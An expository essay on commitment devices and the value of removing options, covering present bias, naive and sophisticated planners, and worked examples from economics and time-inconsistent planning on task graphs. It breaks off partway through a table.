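# Commitment Devices and the Value of Removing Options

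## When having fewer options can be worth more

A commitment device is an arrangement by which an agent removes some of its own future options or makes them less attractive. A saver who locks money in an account until a fixed date uses one, and so did Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship passed the Sirens. In the mid-1950s, economists described two kinds of agents who do better with fewer options. Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied negotiators who bind themselves to influence an opponent, while Robert Strotz studied people who restrict what their later selves can do.

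Removing one's own options is a strange thing for a rational agent to do. The essay *Harmful Options* describes the ordinary intuition that an extra option is at worst useless, because someone who is doing X and is offered a Y known to be worse can simply keep doing X. This intuition is correct under certain assumptions, and commitment is valuable only when one of them fails.

### Why more options never hurt an ideal chooser

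An agent's present self first fixes a menu, the set of options from which the later self, the same agent at a later date, will choose. Circumstances then become known, such as the weather, an illness or a lost job. Finally, the later self picks one option from the menu. A menu is restricted if the present self has removed some options in advance.

Write M for the menu, s for the circumstances, p(s) for their probability, u(a, s) for the present self's utility from option a in circumstances s, and c(M, s) for the option that the later self picks. To the present self, the menu is worth

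V(M) = Σ p(s) · u(c(M, s), s), summed over all circumstances s.

The utility in this expression is the present self's, even where the later self chooses by some other standard.

Now suppose that the later self always picks the option with the highest u, and let N be a restricted version of M. Then

max of u(a, s) over N ≤ max of u(a, s) over M, for every s,

and therefore V(N) ≤ V(M).

The upper line holds because the best option in N is also available in M. The lower line is the average of the upper one over all circumstances. In the lecture notes *Preference for Commitment*, Dean (2022) makes the same argument one option at a time. If a new option beats everything already on the menu, the chooser takes it and gains; otherwise, the chooser can ignore it and loses nothing.

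When circumstances are uncertain, the larger menu is often strictly better. Dean's example is a person who must decide now which drinks will be on offer on the first of March. Suppose that cocoa is worth 10 on a cold day and 2 on a warm one, that lemonade is worth 2 and 10, and that cold and warm days are equally likely. A menu with only one of the drinks is worth 6 on average, while a menu with both is worth 10 because the person can choose after seeing the weather. The difference of 4 is the value of flexibility. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences of this kind, in which a set of options is at least as good as any of its subsets and two sets together can be strictly better than either alone. Without uncertainty, the combined set would be worth only as much as the better of the two.

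Removing options is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs a real disadvantage, which requires at least one assumption in the proof to fail. The later self may rank the options by values other than u. It may share the present self's values and still choose badly, because it misjudges the options or goes by a proxy, a measure that only roughly tracks what it wants. An option may also do harm merely by being available. Dean describes a dieter who would rather eat at a restaurant that serves fish and salad than at one that also serves burgers. The dieter may expect to give in and order the burger, which is a problem of choice, or may expect to resist it and find resisting unpleasant, in which case the burger does harm just by being on the menu. Long menus can also be tiring to read.

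Finally, the proof uses the same probabilities p(s) for both menus. This is reasonable when s describes the weather, which does not depend on what drinks are in the cupboard, but not when s includes the actions of other people, who may see the menu and respond to it.

### When other people react

Schelling's buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows the true figure, a refusal to go higher is hard to believe. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who understands this can take the $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling stressed that the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing if the seller does not know about the bet. The device can also fail if the seller pays the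 third party to release the buyer, or if the seller has already bound himself to a price of $19,000, in which case there is no sale. The game of chicken has the same structure. Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, described it as the model for the brinkmanship of the nuclear powers. Two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves first loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving and a crash, but if both do it, neither can avoid the collision. According to an article in the New Statesman, such a move could be rational, and the logic behind it made the game more dangerous.

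In a small simulation of two-player games with random payoffs, deleting one of a player's options raised that player's own equilibrium payoff in usually under a third of cases, and the opponent's in about half. (In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone.) Random games are a poor sample of real ones, so these proportions should not carry much weight. Sometimes both players have to give up options. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) constructs a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which a commitment by one player achieves nothing, but removing options in turn raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. Commitment can also work against a seller. *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (Burgh, Melo and Shum, 2026) models a shopper who fixes a budget of b dollars for one category of goods. At price p she buys b/p units, so the seller takes in b dollars at any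 price she is willing to pay and gains nothing by raising it. A shopper who insists on a fixed quantity would pay more as the price rose. The drawback of the budget is that she can no longer move money to whichever category turns out to be more valuable. She gains from the budget if the ratio of the marked-up price to the competitive price exceeds 1 + Δ/v̄, where v̄ is the average value of a unit to her and Δ is the distance of the high and low values from that average. With possible values of 12 and 8, the markup has to exceed 20%. This shopper is patient and never tempted, so her whole gain comes from the seller's response. That gain depends on her insisting on a fixed quantity when she has no budget. In the same model, a shopper who readily shifts her spending to substitutes gives the seller no reason to mark up, even without a budget.

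From here on the subject is one agent and its later self, with nobody else reacting to the menu.

### Learning and value drift

A later self who departs from the plan is not necessarily making a mistake. Someone who plans to save but falls ill and spends the money on an operation is acting on new information, and the present self would have spent it too had it known about the illness. The utility u(a, s) allows for this because it depends on the circumstances as well as the option.

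Value drift is a change in an agent's values that its present self does not endorse. A later self whose values have drifted ranks the options by a different function, w(a, s), so it can disagree with the present self even when both know the same facts. We can distinguish drift from learning by imagining that the present self knows everything the later self will know, and asking what it would choose. If it would choose as the later self does, the later self has only learned, and a large menu lets it use what it has learned. Otherwise, the later self has either changed its values or made a mistake, and a large menu gives it more ways to depart from what the present self wants.

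The endorsement condition excludes changes in values that a person wants. Someone who takes up the piano in the hope of coming to love music, for example, has no reason to protect herself from that change. The definition also leaves open which values are better. A change counts as drift from the present self's point of view, and a later self may well think the old values were mistaken.

In practice, learning and drift are hard to tell apart. Someone who sees only that the savings are gone does not know whether there was an emergency or a change of heart. The present self is in an even worse position, because it must choose which options to remove before either has happened, and the restriction will bind the later self in both cases.

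### The gain from a restriction

A simple formula covers most cases with one agent. It assumes that the later self's choice doesn't depend on the options it rejects. If the later self would choose the fish from a long menu, it would also choose the fish from any shorter menu that includes it. The later self can choose for any reason, including drifted values, an impulse or a wrong estimate.

Let R be the set of circumstances in which the later self, facing the full menu M, would pick one of the options that the restricted menu N lacks. Outside R, the later self makes the same pick from both menus, so those terms cancel. What remains is

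V(N) − V(M) = Σ p(s) · [u(c(N, s), s) − u(c(M, s), s)], summed over s in R.

Removing options matters only in circumstances where the later self would have chosen one of them. In each such circumstance, the gain is the present self's utility from what the later self chooses instead, minus its utility from the original choice. The expected gain is the sum of these differences, each weighted by the probability of its circumstance. If the later self chooses partly at random, a circumstance includes the outcome of the random draw.

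Under this formula, removing an option that the later self would never take gains nothing, however terrible the option is. Removing a mildly bad option that the later self takes every week may gain much more. If the later self always chooses the best option by u, no replacement can improve on the original choice, so every term is zero or negative, which is the earlier result that more options never hurt.

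The formula does not cover a dieter who orders salad from either menu but suffers from seeing the burger. Because the order never changes, the formula gives a gain of zero from removing the burger. Counting the effort of resisting requires a utility that depends on the whole menu, and then the terms outside R no longer cancel.

### An example with saving and spending

An agent has set aside some money, which its later self will either save or spend. The present self values the outcomes as follows.

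| Circumstances | Probability | Saving | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 0.8 | 10 | 4 |
| Emergency | 0.2 | 0 | 15 |

In an emergency, the later self always spends, as the present self wants. In normal times, the present self wants the later self to save, but the later self spends with probability d. It may do so because its values have drifted, because it gives in to temptation, or because it misjudges the situation. Whatever the reason, the present self loses 6 when the later self spends in normal times.

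The emergency contributes 0.2 × 15 = 3 to the value of the full menu. Normal times contribute 0.8 × [10(1 − d) + 4d], which is 8 − 4.8d. The full menu is therefore worth 11 − 4.8d. If the present self removes spending, the later self always saves, and the smaller menu is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Removing spending is better when 11 − 4.8d is less than 8, which happens when d exceeds 0.625.

The comparison formula gives the same answer more directly. With probability 0.8d, times are normal and removing the option to spend replaces spending with saving, a gain of 6. With probability 0.2, there is an emergency and the same replacement causes a loss of 15. The expected net gain is therefore 4.8d − 3.

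| d | Full menu | Spending removed | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 8 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 9.8 | 8 | −1.8 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 8 | −0.6 |
| 0.625 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.4 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 8 | 1.8 |

Perhaps surprisingly, the later self has to be very unreliable before removing the option to spend is worthwhile. At d = 0.5, it wastes the money in half of all normal times, and the present self should still leave it free to do so. This is because an emergency is a quarter as likely as normal times, but a mistake then loses two and a half times as much value. Without emergencies, removing the option to spend would be better for any d above zero, since the full menu would be worth 10 − 6d and saving alone would be worth 10. Dean discusses a chooser of this sort, who is tempted half the time and for whom a menu with a good and a tempting option is worth the average of the two.

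A change in the chance of an emergency, here called q, moves the threshold a good deal. Removal gains 6d(1 − q) and loses 15q, so it wins when d exceeds 2.5q/(1 − q). If emergencies have a probability of 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.28. Once q is above 2/7, or roughly 0.29, it passes 1, and removal loses even against a later self who never saves at all. (A penalty on spending, in place of removal, could leave the emergency use open.)

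The result also depends on what the later self does instead of spending. Suppose the menu has a third option, lending the money to an unreliable friend, which the present self values at 1 in normal times and at 0 in an emergency. Suppose also that a later self who would have spent the money in normal times lends it if it cannot spend. Removing only spending then replaces an outcome worth 4 with one worth 1, and the net gain becomes −2.4d − 3, which is negative for every d. The present self would have to remove lending as well to get back to 4.8d − 3. A partial restriction can therefore be worse than none, even when the later self very often misuses the option it removes.

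The present self also has to forecast d, and a wrong forecast can lead it to choose the worse menu. If it believes that d is 0.3 when the true figure is 0.9, it keeps the full menu and expects a value of 9.56. The full menu is actually worth 6.68, and removing spending would have given it 8.

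## Present bias and binding oneself in advance

In the saving example, the later self wasted the money with probability d. One possible reason is present bias, the extra weight that people put on whatever happens now. The present self can often predict its effects. Someone who knows how strongly she favours the present can work out which of her plans she will abandon and how much she would pay to stop herself.

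### Why people abandon good plans

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume over several years. The person faces no uncertainty, so he never learns anything new. On date τ, he weights the satisfaction he will get on date t by λ(t − τ), which depends only on how far away date t is. He chooses the plan with the highest weighted total, but he can reconsider it later.

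Whether he keeps to the plan depends on how he compares future dates. Seen from date τ, the weight on date t + 1 relative to date t is

λ(t + 1 − τ) / λ(t − τ).

As τ advances, both dates come nearer. He will keep to his planned division of goods between them only if this ratio stays the same. Since that has to hold for every pair of dates, each extra period of delay must multiply the weight by the same constant k. The weight on something n periods away is then kⁿ, which economists call exponential discounting. With any other weights, the best plan generally changes as time passes, even if nothing unexpected happens.

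Strotz described two ways of dealing with this. Precommitment means using a commitment device, and consistent planning means choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Robert Pollak developed the second idea in 1968 and distinguished people who foresee their changes of plan from people who do not. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) describes a consistent plan as an equilibrium among a person's selves at different dates, in which each self does what it likes best, given what later selves will do.

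When the future is certain, binding himself is better for a person than choosing a plan his later selves will accept, because he gets the plan he wants. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often, and his answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. People also pay to keep options open because they value flexibility.

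### How a preference reverses

Most later work uses a simple set of weights that Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. In 1997, Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied them to the successive selves of one person. On date t, she maximises

U = u(t) + β · [δ · u(t+1) + δ² · u(t+2) + …],

where u(t) is her satisfaction on date t. The factor δ is ordinary patience and applies equally to each period of delay. The factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces everything that is not happening now, so a lower β means a stronger present bias. For one of his graphs, Laibson set β at 0.6 and δ at 0.99. The weight then falls from 1 to 0.594 after one period, but only to 0.588 after two. Psychologists had found that people and animals discount roughly along a hyperbola, steeply at first and then more gently. The simple version imitates this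 pattern, and Laibson called it quasi-hyperbolic.

Suppose that the choice is between a reward x on some date and a larger reward y one period later. When the first date is still n periods away, she compares

βδⁿ · x with βδⁿ⁺¹ · y.

Both sides contain β, so it cancels, and she prefers to wait for y if x < δy. When the first date arrives, x is no longer in the future and loses its β. She now compares x with βδy and takes the smaller reward if x > βδy. She therefore plans to wait and then fails to do so whenever

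βδy < x < δy.

If β is 1, no x satisfies both conditions and she never changes her mind.

Unpleasant work leads to the same reversal. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, someone choosing in February compares 3.5 discounted hours with 4 and picks 1 April. On 1 April, she compares 7 with 4 and puts the work off. Any β below 7/8 produces this reversal.

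### A task with a deadline on Friday or Saturday

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two kinds of people with the same bias. A naive person believes her later selves won't be biased. A sophisticated person knows exactly how biased they will be. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) uses an example adapted from O'Donoghue and Rabin to show that the difference matters in some tasks and not in others.

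A student has to finish a report, which will take 1 unit of effort on Thursday night or 1.5 on Friday night. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, here and in the rest of the section. On Thursday, she discounts Friday's effort to 0.75, which is less than the 1 unit she would spend by working at once. She waits whether she is naive or sophisticated, and ends up spending 1.5 units. Foresight doesn't help because, if she waits, she has no choice but to do the work on Friday.

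Now suppose she can also hand in the report on Saturday, at a cost of 2.25. Each of her selves sees the costs as follows.

| | Work on Thursday | Work on Friday | Work on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday self | 1 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Friday self | – | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Saturday self | – | – | 2.25 |

The naive student waits on Thursday because she expects to work on Friday. On Friday, working on Saturday looks easier, so she waits again and faces an effort of 2.25. The sophisticated student knows on Thursday that she would wait again on Friday. She therefore compares an effort of 1 on Thursday with a discounted effort of 1.125 on Saturday, and does the work on Thursday.

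Adding Saturday, the worst option on the menu, improves the sophisticated student's behaviour. Her loss is 1 instead of 1.5, although she never uses the extra day, so removing Saturday would make her worse off by 0.5. The comparison formula for a single choice, which gives zero for removing an option that nobody takes, does not apply here because Saturday changes what her Friday self would do, and her Thursday self reacts to this.

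An extra option helps in this way only if it is bad enough but not too bad. If the burden of working on Saturday were less than 2, the Thursday self would accept it and the student would finish even later than before. If it were 3 or more, the Friday self would work on Friday, and the Thursday self could safely leave the report to her.

### What a deadline is worth

In the two-day task, both students finish on Friday. Suppose that on Wednesday the sophisticated student can set herself a binding deadline of Thursday night. All the work is still ahead, so she gives it half weight on either day. Friday's work counts as 0.75 and Thursday's as 0.5, so the deadline is worth 0.25 to her. To arrange it, she would accept up to 0.25 of trouble on Wednesday, or a fee of up to 0.5 due later in the week, since she halves the fee too.

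On Thursday, the same deadline would make her bear a cost of 1 instead of 0.75, so she would refuse it even if it were free. If she had already set it, she would pay up to 0.25 immediately to get out of it. She therefore has to adopt the device before the temptation arrives, and cancelling it afterwards has to be difficult or expensive. Strotz noticed that the US Army offered volunteers a leave that began on the day they enlisted. He thought this appealed to people who wanted the army to take charge of their lives, but not immediately.

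For a sophisticated student with any β below 2/3, the deadline is worth 0.5β to her on Wednesday and 1.5β − 1, which is negative, on Thursday. At a higher β, she would do the work on Thursday anyway.

| β | Without a deadline, she works on | Worth of the deadline on Wednesday | Worth of the deadline on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Thursday | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Friday | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | Friday | 0.25 | −0.25 |
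| 0.3 | Friday | 0.15 | −0.55 |

A stronger present bias can make commitment less attractive. When β is below 2/3, the deadline saves the same 0.5 of effort whatever the value of β, but a more biased student cares less on Wednesday about effort later in the week, so she will give up less to save it. On Thursday, she is also more eager to escape the deadline. People who most need a commitment device may therefore be less willing than others to give something up for it.

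A weak bias can also do a lot of damage if it applies every day. Suppose that β is 0.9 and that the cost of a task grows by 5% a day. A naive person always prefers to do the task tomorrow, because 0.9 × 1.05 is less than 1, and she always believes that she will. After thirty days the cost has more than quadrupled. A sophisticated person knows how long she would wait, and a delay of three days looks worse to her than starting now (0.9 × 1.05³ is about 1.04), so she starts within two days. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that if costs are immediate and both costs and rewards have an upper limit, a slight bias can cause large losses only for naive people.

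Yet a naive person sees no reason to bind herself. On Wednesday the naive student expects to finish on Thursday, so the deadline is worth nothing to her. In *Commitment*, Collins gives an example of someone who turns down a cheap and effective device because of such a belief. A shopper can spend on small pleasures worth 10 in each of three months, or save for a jacket that will be worth 45 in the third. If she saves only in the first month, she can buy a pleasure worth 20 in the second and another worth 10 in the third. The shop also offers lay-by, which means it takes a deposit and keeps the jacket for her, for a fee worth 1. In the first month, she values her options as follows.

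| Course | Value in the first month |
|---|---|
| Save for the jacket without help | 22.5 |
| Use lay-by | 21.5 |
| Spend from the start | 20 |
| Save for one month, then spend | 15 |

In the second month, spending would be worth 25 to her and continuing to save only 22.5. A sophisticated shopper foresees this and rules out saving without help, the first row of the table. She chooses lay-by, and would do so at any fee below 2.5. A naive shopper rejects lay-by because saving without help looks better by 1. She then spends her savings in the second month, which is the worst option in the table.

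### Where foresight is not enough

Without a commitment device, a sophisticated person can only plan around her later selves, and the results may be poor. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper brings a later benefit of 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday. Writing it also means missing televised sport, which is worth 3 to her on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is therefore the best day, with a net value of 10, against 9 for Friday and 5 for Sunday.

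She knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off, since writing it then would be worth 9 − 8 = 1 and waiting would be worth half of 5, or 2.5. So on Friday she compares writing now, which is worth 6 − 3 = 3, with writing on Sunday, which is worth 2.5. She writes the paper on Friday, earlier than someone with no bias would. On Friday, a binding appointment to write it on Saturday would be worth 5 to her, 2 more than writing immediately, so she would give up as much as 2 to have one.

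Foresight can even lead to a worse outcome when the reward is immediate. In another of their examples, someone has a ticket for one film, and the films showing over the next four weeks are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A naive person plans to wait for the last film but gives in during the third week and gets 8. A sophisticated person knows that she would give in during the third week, so she would see no point in waiting in the second week. She foresees this too, so she goes in the first week and gets 3.

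If the cinema cancelled the third film, both of them would get 13. In the first and second weeks, the last film is worth 6.5 to them, which is more than the 3 or 5 they could get by going that week, and in the third week there would be no film to tempt them. The sophisticated person would gain 10 from losing a film that she was never going to see. An unused option makes waiting pointless here, whereas in the report example one kept the student from delaying, so we can't tell which options to remove just by looking at the ones people choose.

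### Locking money away

Laibson's model applies the same reasoning to saving. A saver can hold money in a liquid account or in an illiquid asset that takes one period to sell. She can borrow against the asset, but the loan takes just as long to arrive. Both pay the same return and there is no uncertainty, so someone without present bias would have no reason to prefer the asset. A sophisticated saver with present bias finds the asset useful because of the delay. Her later self can start a sale at any time, but only a still later self can spend the proceeds, so selling brings no immediate reward.

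Suppose $90 has to last for the next two periods without interest, and utility is the logarithm of spending, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The present self wants to spend $45 in each period. But when the first period arrives, the later self wants to spend twice as much then as in the second, so with free access to the money it spends $60 and then $30. If the present self puts $45 into the illiquid asset, the later self can spend only the remaining $45 in the first period. The present self values this limit about as much as an extra $5.50 in a liquid account.

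The asset can restrict the use of wealth but not of wages. If $60 of the $90 arrives as wages in the first period, the later self can spend all $60, even if the present self has locked away the other $30. A contract that forced the later self to hand over part of her pay would solve this. Laibson excludes such contracts because the later self would renegotiate them, and because American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the other party's loss, which here is zero if she keeps her pay.

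Laibson reports that at the end of 1994, over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets held by American households was illiquid, including pension funds, houses and land. These assets could serve as commitment devices, but the figure is weak evidence that people want them for that purpose because, as Laibson acknowledges, houses and pensions have other attractions. His model implies that financial innovations that make these assets easier to sell or borrow against may leave people worse off by giving their later selves more options.

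### Underestimating one's own bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. Some people join Christmas clubs, savings schemes that hold their money until the holidays, which a naive person would have no reason to do. But people also keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit smoking tomorrow. A partly naive person knows that she is biased but thinks her β is higher than it is, so she may choose a commitment device that is too weak.

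In the two-day report example, suppose the student can't rule out Friday this time, but on Wednesday she can agree to pay a fine f on Friday if she finishes that day. On Thursday she will work at once if 0.5 × (1.5 + f) is at least 1, so the fine has to be at least 0.5. If she believes her β is 0.6, she will instead calculate that 0.6 × (1.5 + f) must be at least 1, and conclude that a fine of 0.17 is enough.

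If nothing could go wrong, the student might as well choose an enormous fine. Collins makes this point about a smoker who stakes money on quitting. If the penalty works, the smoker never pays it, however large it is. But suppose there is a small chance that the student will fall ill on Thursday and have to finish on Friday. A larger fine is then a real risk, so she picks the smallest one she thinks will work. If she is well on Thursday, working costs her 1, while waiting and paying the fine seems to cost about 0.83. She waits, and her total cost is 1.67, which is more than it would have been with no device.

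The next table shows what happens at other beliefs, when her true β is 0.5 and she is well on Thursday.

| β she believes she has | Fine she sets | She works on | Cost of work and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Thursday | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.32 | Friday | 1.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | Friday | 1.67 |
| 2/3 or more | None | Friday | 1.5 |

In this example, a student who slightly underestimates her present bias loses the most. She sets a substantial fine that is just too small to change what she does, and then has to pay it. A completely naive student loses less because she sets no fine. Someone unsure of her own β would do well to set the fine somewhat above the level she calculates, though she would lose more if she fell ill. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that in tasks with many steps, overestimating one's bias is safer than underestimating it, even without a commitment device.

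## Removing options from tasks with many steps

In the cinema and report examples, we could work out by hand which option to remove. A thesis or a long course has many more steps and ways to put work off. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) introduced a model that covers all such tasks. We can use it to ask how much damage present bias does in the worst case, and how much of it a restricted menu prevents.

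### A task as a graph

The model represents a task as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point, or node, is a state of progress. Each arrow, or edge, is something the agent can do next, at a certain cost, and no sequence of edges leads back to an earlier state. The agent has to get from a start node to a goal. At every node, she judges each route to the goal by

b · (cost of the next edge) + (cost of all later edges),

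where b = 1/β. This ranks the routes in the same way as multiplying all later costs by β, and again δ is 1. She takes the first edge of the route that looks cheapest, then repeats the calculation at the next node. In adding up the later costs, a naive agent assumes that her later selves will take the cheapest route, while a sophisticated one works backwards from the goal to find the route they will really take.

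Kleinberg and Oren give the example of a student who has to finish two projects during a three-week course. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16 to her, and she drops out if the remaining cost looks larger than that. She multiplies the current week's cost by b, which is 2. Suppose she is naive and does nothing in the first week. In the second week, doing one project now and one later looks like 2 × 4 + 4 = 12, while doing both in the last week looks like 2 × 1 + 9 = 11, so she waits. In the last week, doing both looks like 2 × 9 = 18, so she drops out.

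The instructor can prevent this by requiring the first project by the end of the second week. This rule deletes one node from the graph, the state in which two weeks have passed and the student has finished no projects. The student now does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes at a total cost of 9. A sophisticated student would do the same without the rule, because she would know in the second week that if she waited, she would drop out in the third.

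### How expensive delay can become

When b is 2, a naive agent will keep putting off a task even if its cost grows by a factor of 1.9 every day, just as the person with a weaker bias did when the cost grew by 5%. If the task costs 1 today and the final deadline is ten days away, she ends up doing it at a cost of 613. Her cost relative to the optimum grows exponentially with the number of days.

The graph of this task is a fan, a line of nodes that each have their own edge to the goal. Kleinberg and Oren proved that a naive agent's total effort can be exponentially above the optimum only in tasks that contain a large fan. Finding the fan may require ignoring the direction of the edges and merging neighbouring nodes. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) proved an exact limit. If a task contains no fan with k nodes along its line, a naive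 agent's total effort is at most b^(k−2) times the optimum. For example, if b is 2 and the task contains no fan of five nodes, the limit is eight times the optimum. A task's designer can therefore limit the excess effort by allowing few successive chances to postpone the task.

A sophisticated agent never pays more than b times the optimum, however large the task. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues works backwards from the goal. Write C(u) for what she actually pays from node u onwards and O(u) for the lowest possible cost, and suppose that C ≤ b · O at every node closer to the goal. The best route from u starts with an edge of cost c to some node v. To her, going to v looks like

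b · c + C(v) ≤ b · c + b · O(v) = b · O(u).

She takes the edge with the lowest perceived cost, so the perceived cost of her choice is at most b · O(u). The real cost is no higher than the perceived cost, because b only inflates costs, so C(u) ≤ b · O(u).

Removing options can therefore cut a sophisticated agent's costs by at most a factor of b, but there is no such limit for a naive agent. An agent who overestimates her bias as b′ has a cost of at most b′ times the optimum, while any underestimate can again lead to exponential losses.

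These results describe the worst possible graphs, and agents waste less effort on many real tasks. Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2021), in *Present-Biased Optimization*, studied agents who collect a set of items, such as the books needed to learn a list of concepts, and who always begin with the easiest item in their planned set. A naive agent who takes k steps then spends at most k times the minimum effort. A bias that varies can also do less harm than a constant one. According to *Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016), if the bias changes at random from step to step and is close to zero often enough, a naive agent's effort in a certain class of tasks stays within a constant factor of the minimum, whereas with a constant bias that factor can grow in proportion to the length of the task.

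### When the steps bring rewards

The comparison between naive and sophisticated agents reverses when the edges bring rewards instead of costs and the agent multiplies the next reward by b. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a naive agent then always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small fraction of it.

Their example is again a fan, with b = 2 and five nodes in a row whose exits are worth 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and 13.03. The agent can use only one exit and earns nothing for moving to the next node. The table shows how a sophisticated agent compares leaving with going on.

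| Node | Exit is worth | Leaving looks like | Going on looks like | Going on, with the fourth exit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 13.03 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.61 | 13.03 |
| 3 | 3.61 | 7.22 | 6.86 | 13.03 |
| 4 | 6.86 | 13.72 | 13.03 | 13.03 (no exit) |

At the fourth node she would leave, since 13.72 is more than 13.03. At the third node she knows this, so going on is worth only 6.86 to her and she would leave there too. The same reasoning applies at the second and first nodes, so she leaves immediately and collects 1. A naive agent expects to reach the last exit, keeps going until the fourth node and leaves with 6.86.

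If we delete the fourth exit, a sophisticated agent who reaches the fourth node has to continue to the fifth. At each earlier node, continuing now leads to a reward of 13.03, which is worth more to her than leaving, so she goes to the end. Deleting the first exit, which she would otherwise have used, would have raised her reward only to 1.9, because she would have left at the second. Deleting the second or third would have raised it to 3.61 or 6.86. The most valuable exit to delete is therefore the one furthest from the exit she would otherwise use, excluding the last, which has to stay. The earlier example of the cinema with four films is a small fan of this kind.

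### What a few deletions can guarantee

In a fan with eleven exits, the reward at the end would be 613, but a sophisticated agent would still leave with 1. Deleting one exit corrects this in any such fan, but other graphs have many branching routes, and no single exit causes the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a guarantee for any task with n nodes and |E| edges, where n is larger than b. For any k above 2, there is some set of at most 2|E|/k edges whose removal ensures that a sophisticated agent collects at least a fraction n^(−k) of the best possible reward.

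To see why, let R be the best possible reward, and divide the edges worth between R/n^(k+1) and R into k overlapping bands, where band j runs from R/n^(j+1) to R/n^(j−1). No edge lies in more than two bands, so at least one band contains at most 2|E|/k edges. Remove all the edges in that band except those on the best route.

Any remaining edge that leads off the best route is now either large, worth at least R/n^(j−1), or tiny, worth at most R/n^(j+1). If the agent leaves the route for a large reward, she already has enough. A tiny reward may also tempt her away, but she overvalues it by only b − 1 times its size, so she gives up at most (b − 1)R/n^(j+1) by taking it. Over at most n steps, these losses add up to no more than (b − 1)R/n^j. She is left with at least

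R/n^(j−1) − (b − 1)R/n^j ≥ R/n^j,

because n is larger than b. Since j is at most k, this is at least R/n^k.

In their introduction, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a much stronger guarantee than they prove. If ε is the fraction of edges removed, they put the agent's share at about n^(−ε/2), but the theorem and its proof support only n^(−2/ε).

In a fan with 1,000 exits, each worth 1.9 times the one before, and with b equal to 2, an unrestricted agent collects one part in 10^278 of the best reward. Removing a tenth of the edges, which means setting k at 20, guarantees her about one part in 10^60. That is a vast improvement, but still too small to rely on. The theorem doesn't help with small tasks. In the fan with five exits, setting k at 3 lets us remove six of the nine edges but guarantees only 1/216 of the best reward, and the agent already gets 1/13 with every exit open.

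The theorem is also only of interest if we can't remove very much. The model has no uncertainty, so flexibility has no value in it, and the agent would get the full reward if we deleted everything except the best route.

### Paying for rewards and adding bypasses

Kleinberg and colleagues compare deletion with two other commitment devices. With the first, the agent pays some amount before she starts and spreads the same amount over the edges as extra rewards. In the fan with five exits, a bonus of 0.35 for moving from the fourth node to the fifth is enough to keep her going. At the fourth node, she counts the bonus double because it is immediate, so she values going on at 13.73 and leaving at 13.72. The payment feels like 0.70 when she makes it, and it raises her reward from 1 to more than 13.

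In other fans she can't afford the bonus. Let b be 4 and let each exit be worth 12/7 times the one before. Any bonus large enough to keep a later self going then feels more expensive to her than everything she would gain from it, so she leaves at the first exit however many there are. (This construction needs b to be above about 2.6, since otherwise the exits do not grow.)

The second device is a bypass, an added edge that brings no reward but leads directly to a later node. A bypass from the first node to the last node of the five-exit fan would bring the agent 13.03. In the cinema example, she could take a bypass in the first week by exchanging her ticket for one valid only for the last film.

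Bypasses have a much better guarantee than deletions. The best route has at most n edges, so at least one of them is worth R/n or more, and a bypass can take the agent directly to it. She will use the bypass unless she was already going to collect at least R/(bn), so she ends up with at least that much. In the fan with 1,000 exits, this is about 1/2,000 of the best reward, compared with 1/10^60 for the deletion theorem. Although a bypass adds an option, it has no exits along the way, so an agent who takes it is committed to finishing it. Deletions are often easier to arrange, since a deadline is enough, whereas many tasks have no way to skip the intermediate steps.

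### Finding the right options to remove

So far we have assumed that somebody knows which edges to delete. For naive agents, this can be very hard to work out. Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, describe a student, Bob, who is considering a week-long course. Passing is worth 59 to him, and b is 3. His options include the following plans.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Total cost |
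|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 46 |
| Slower | 6 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 48 |

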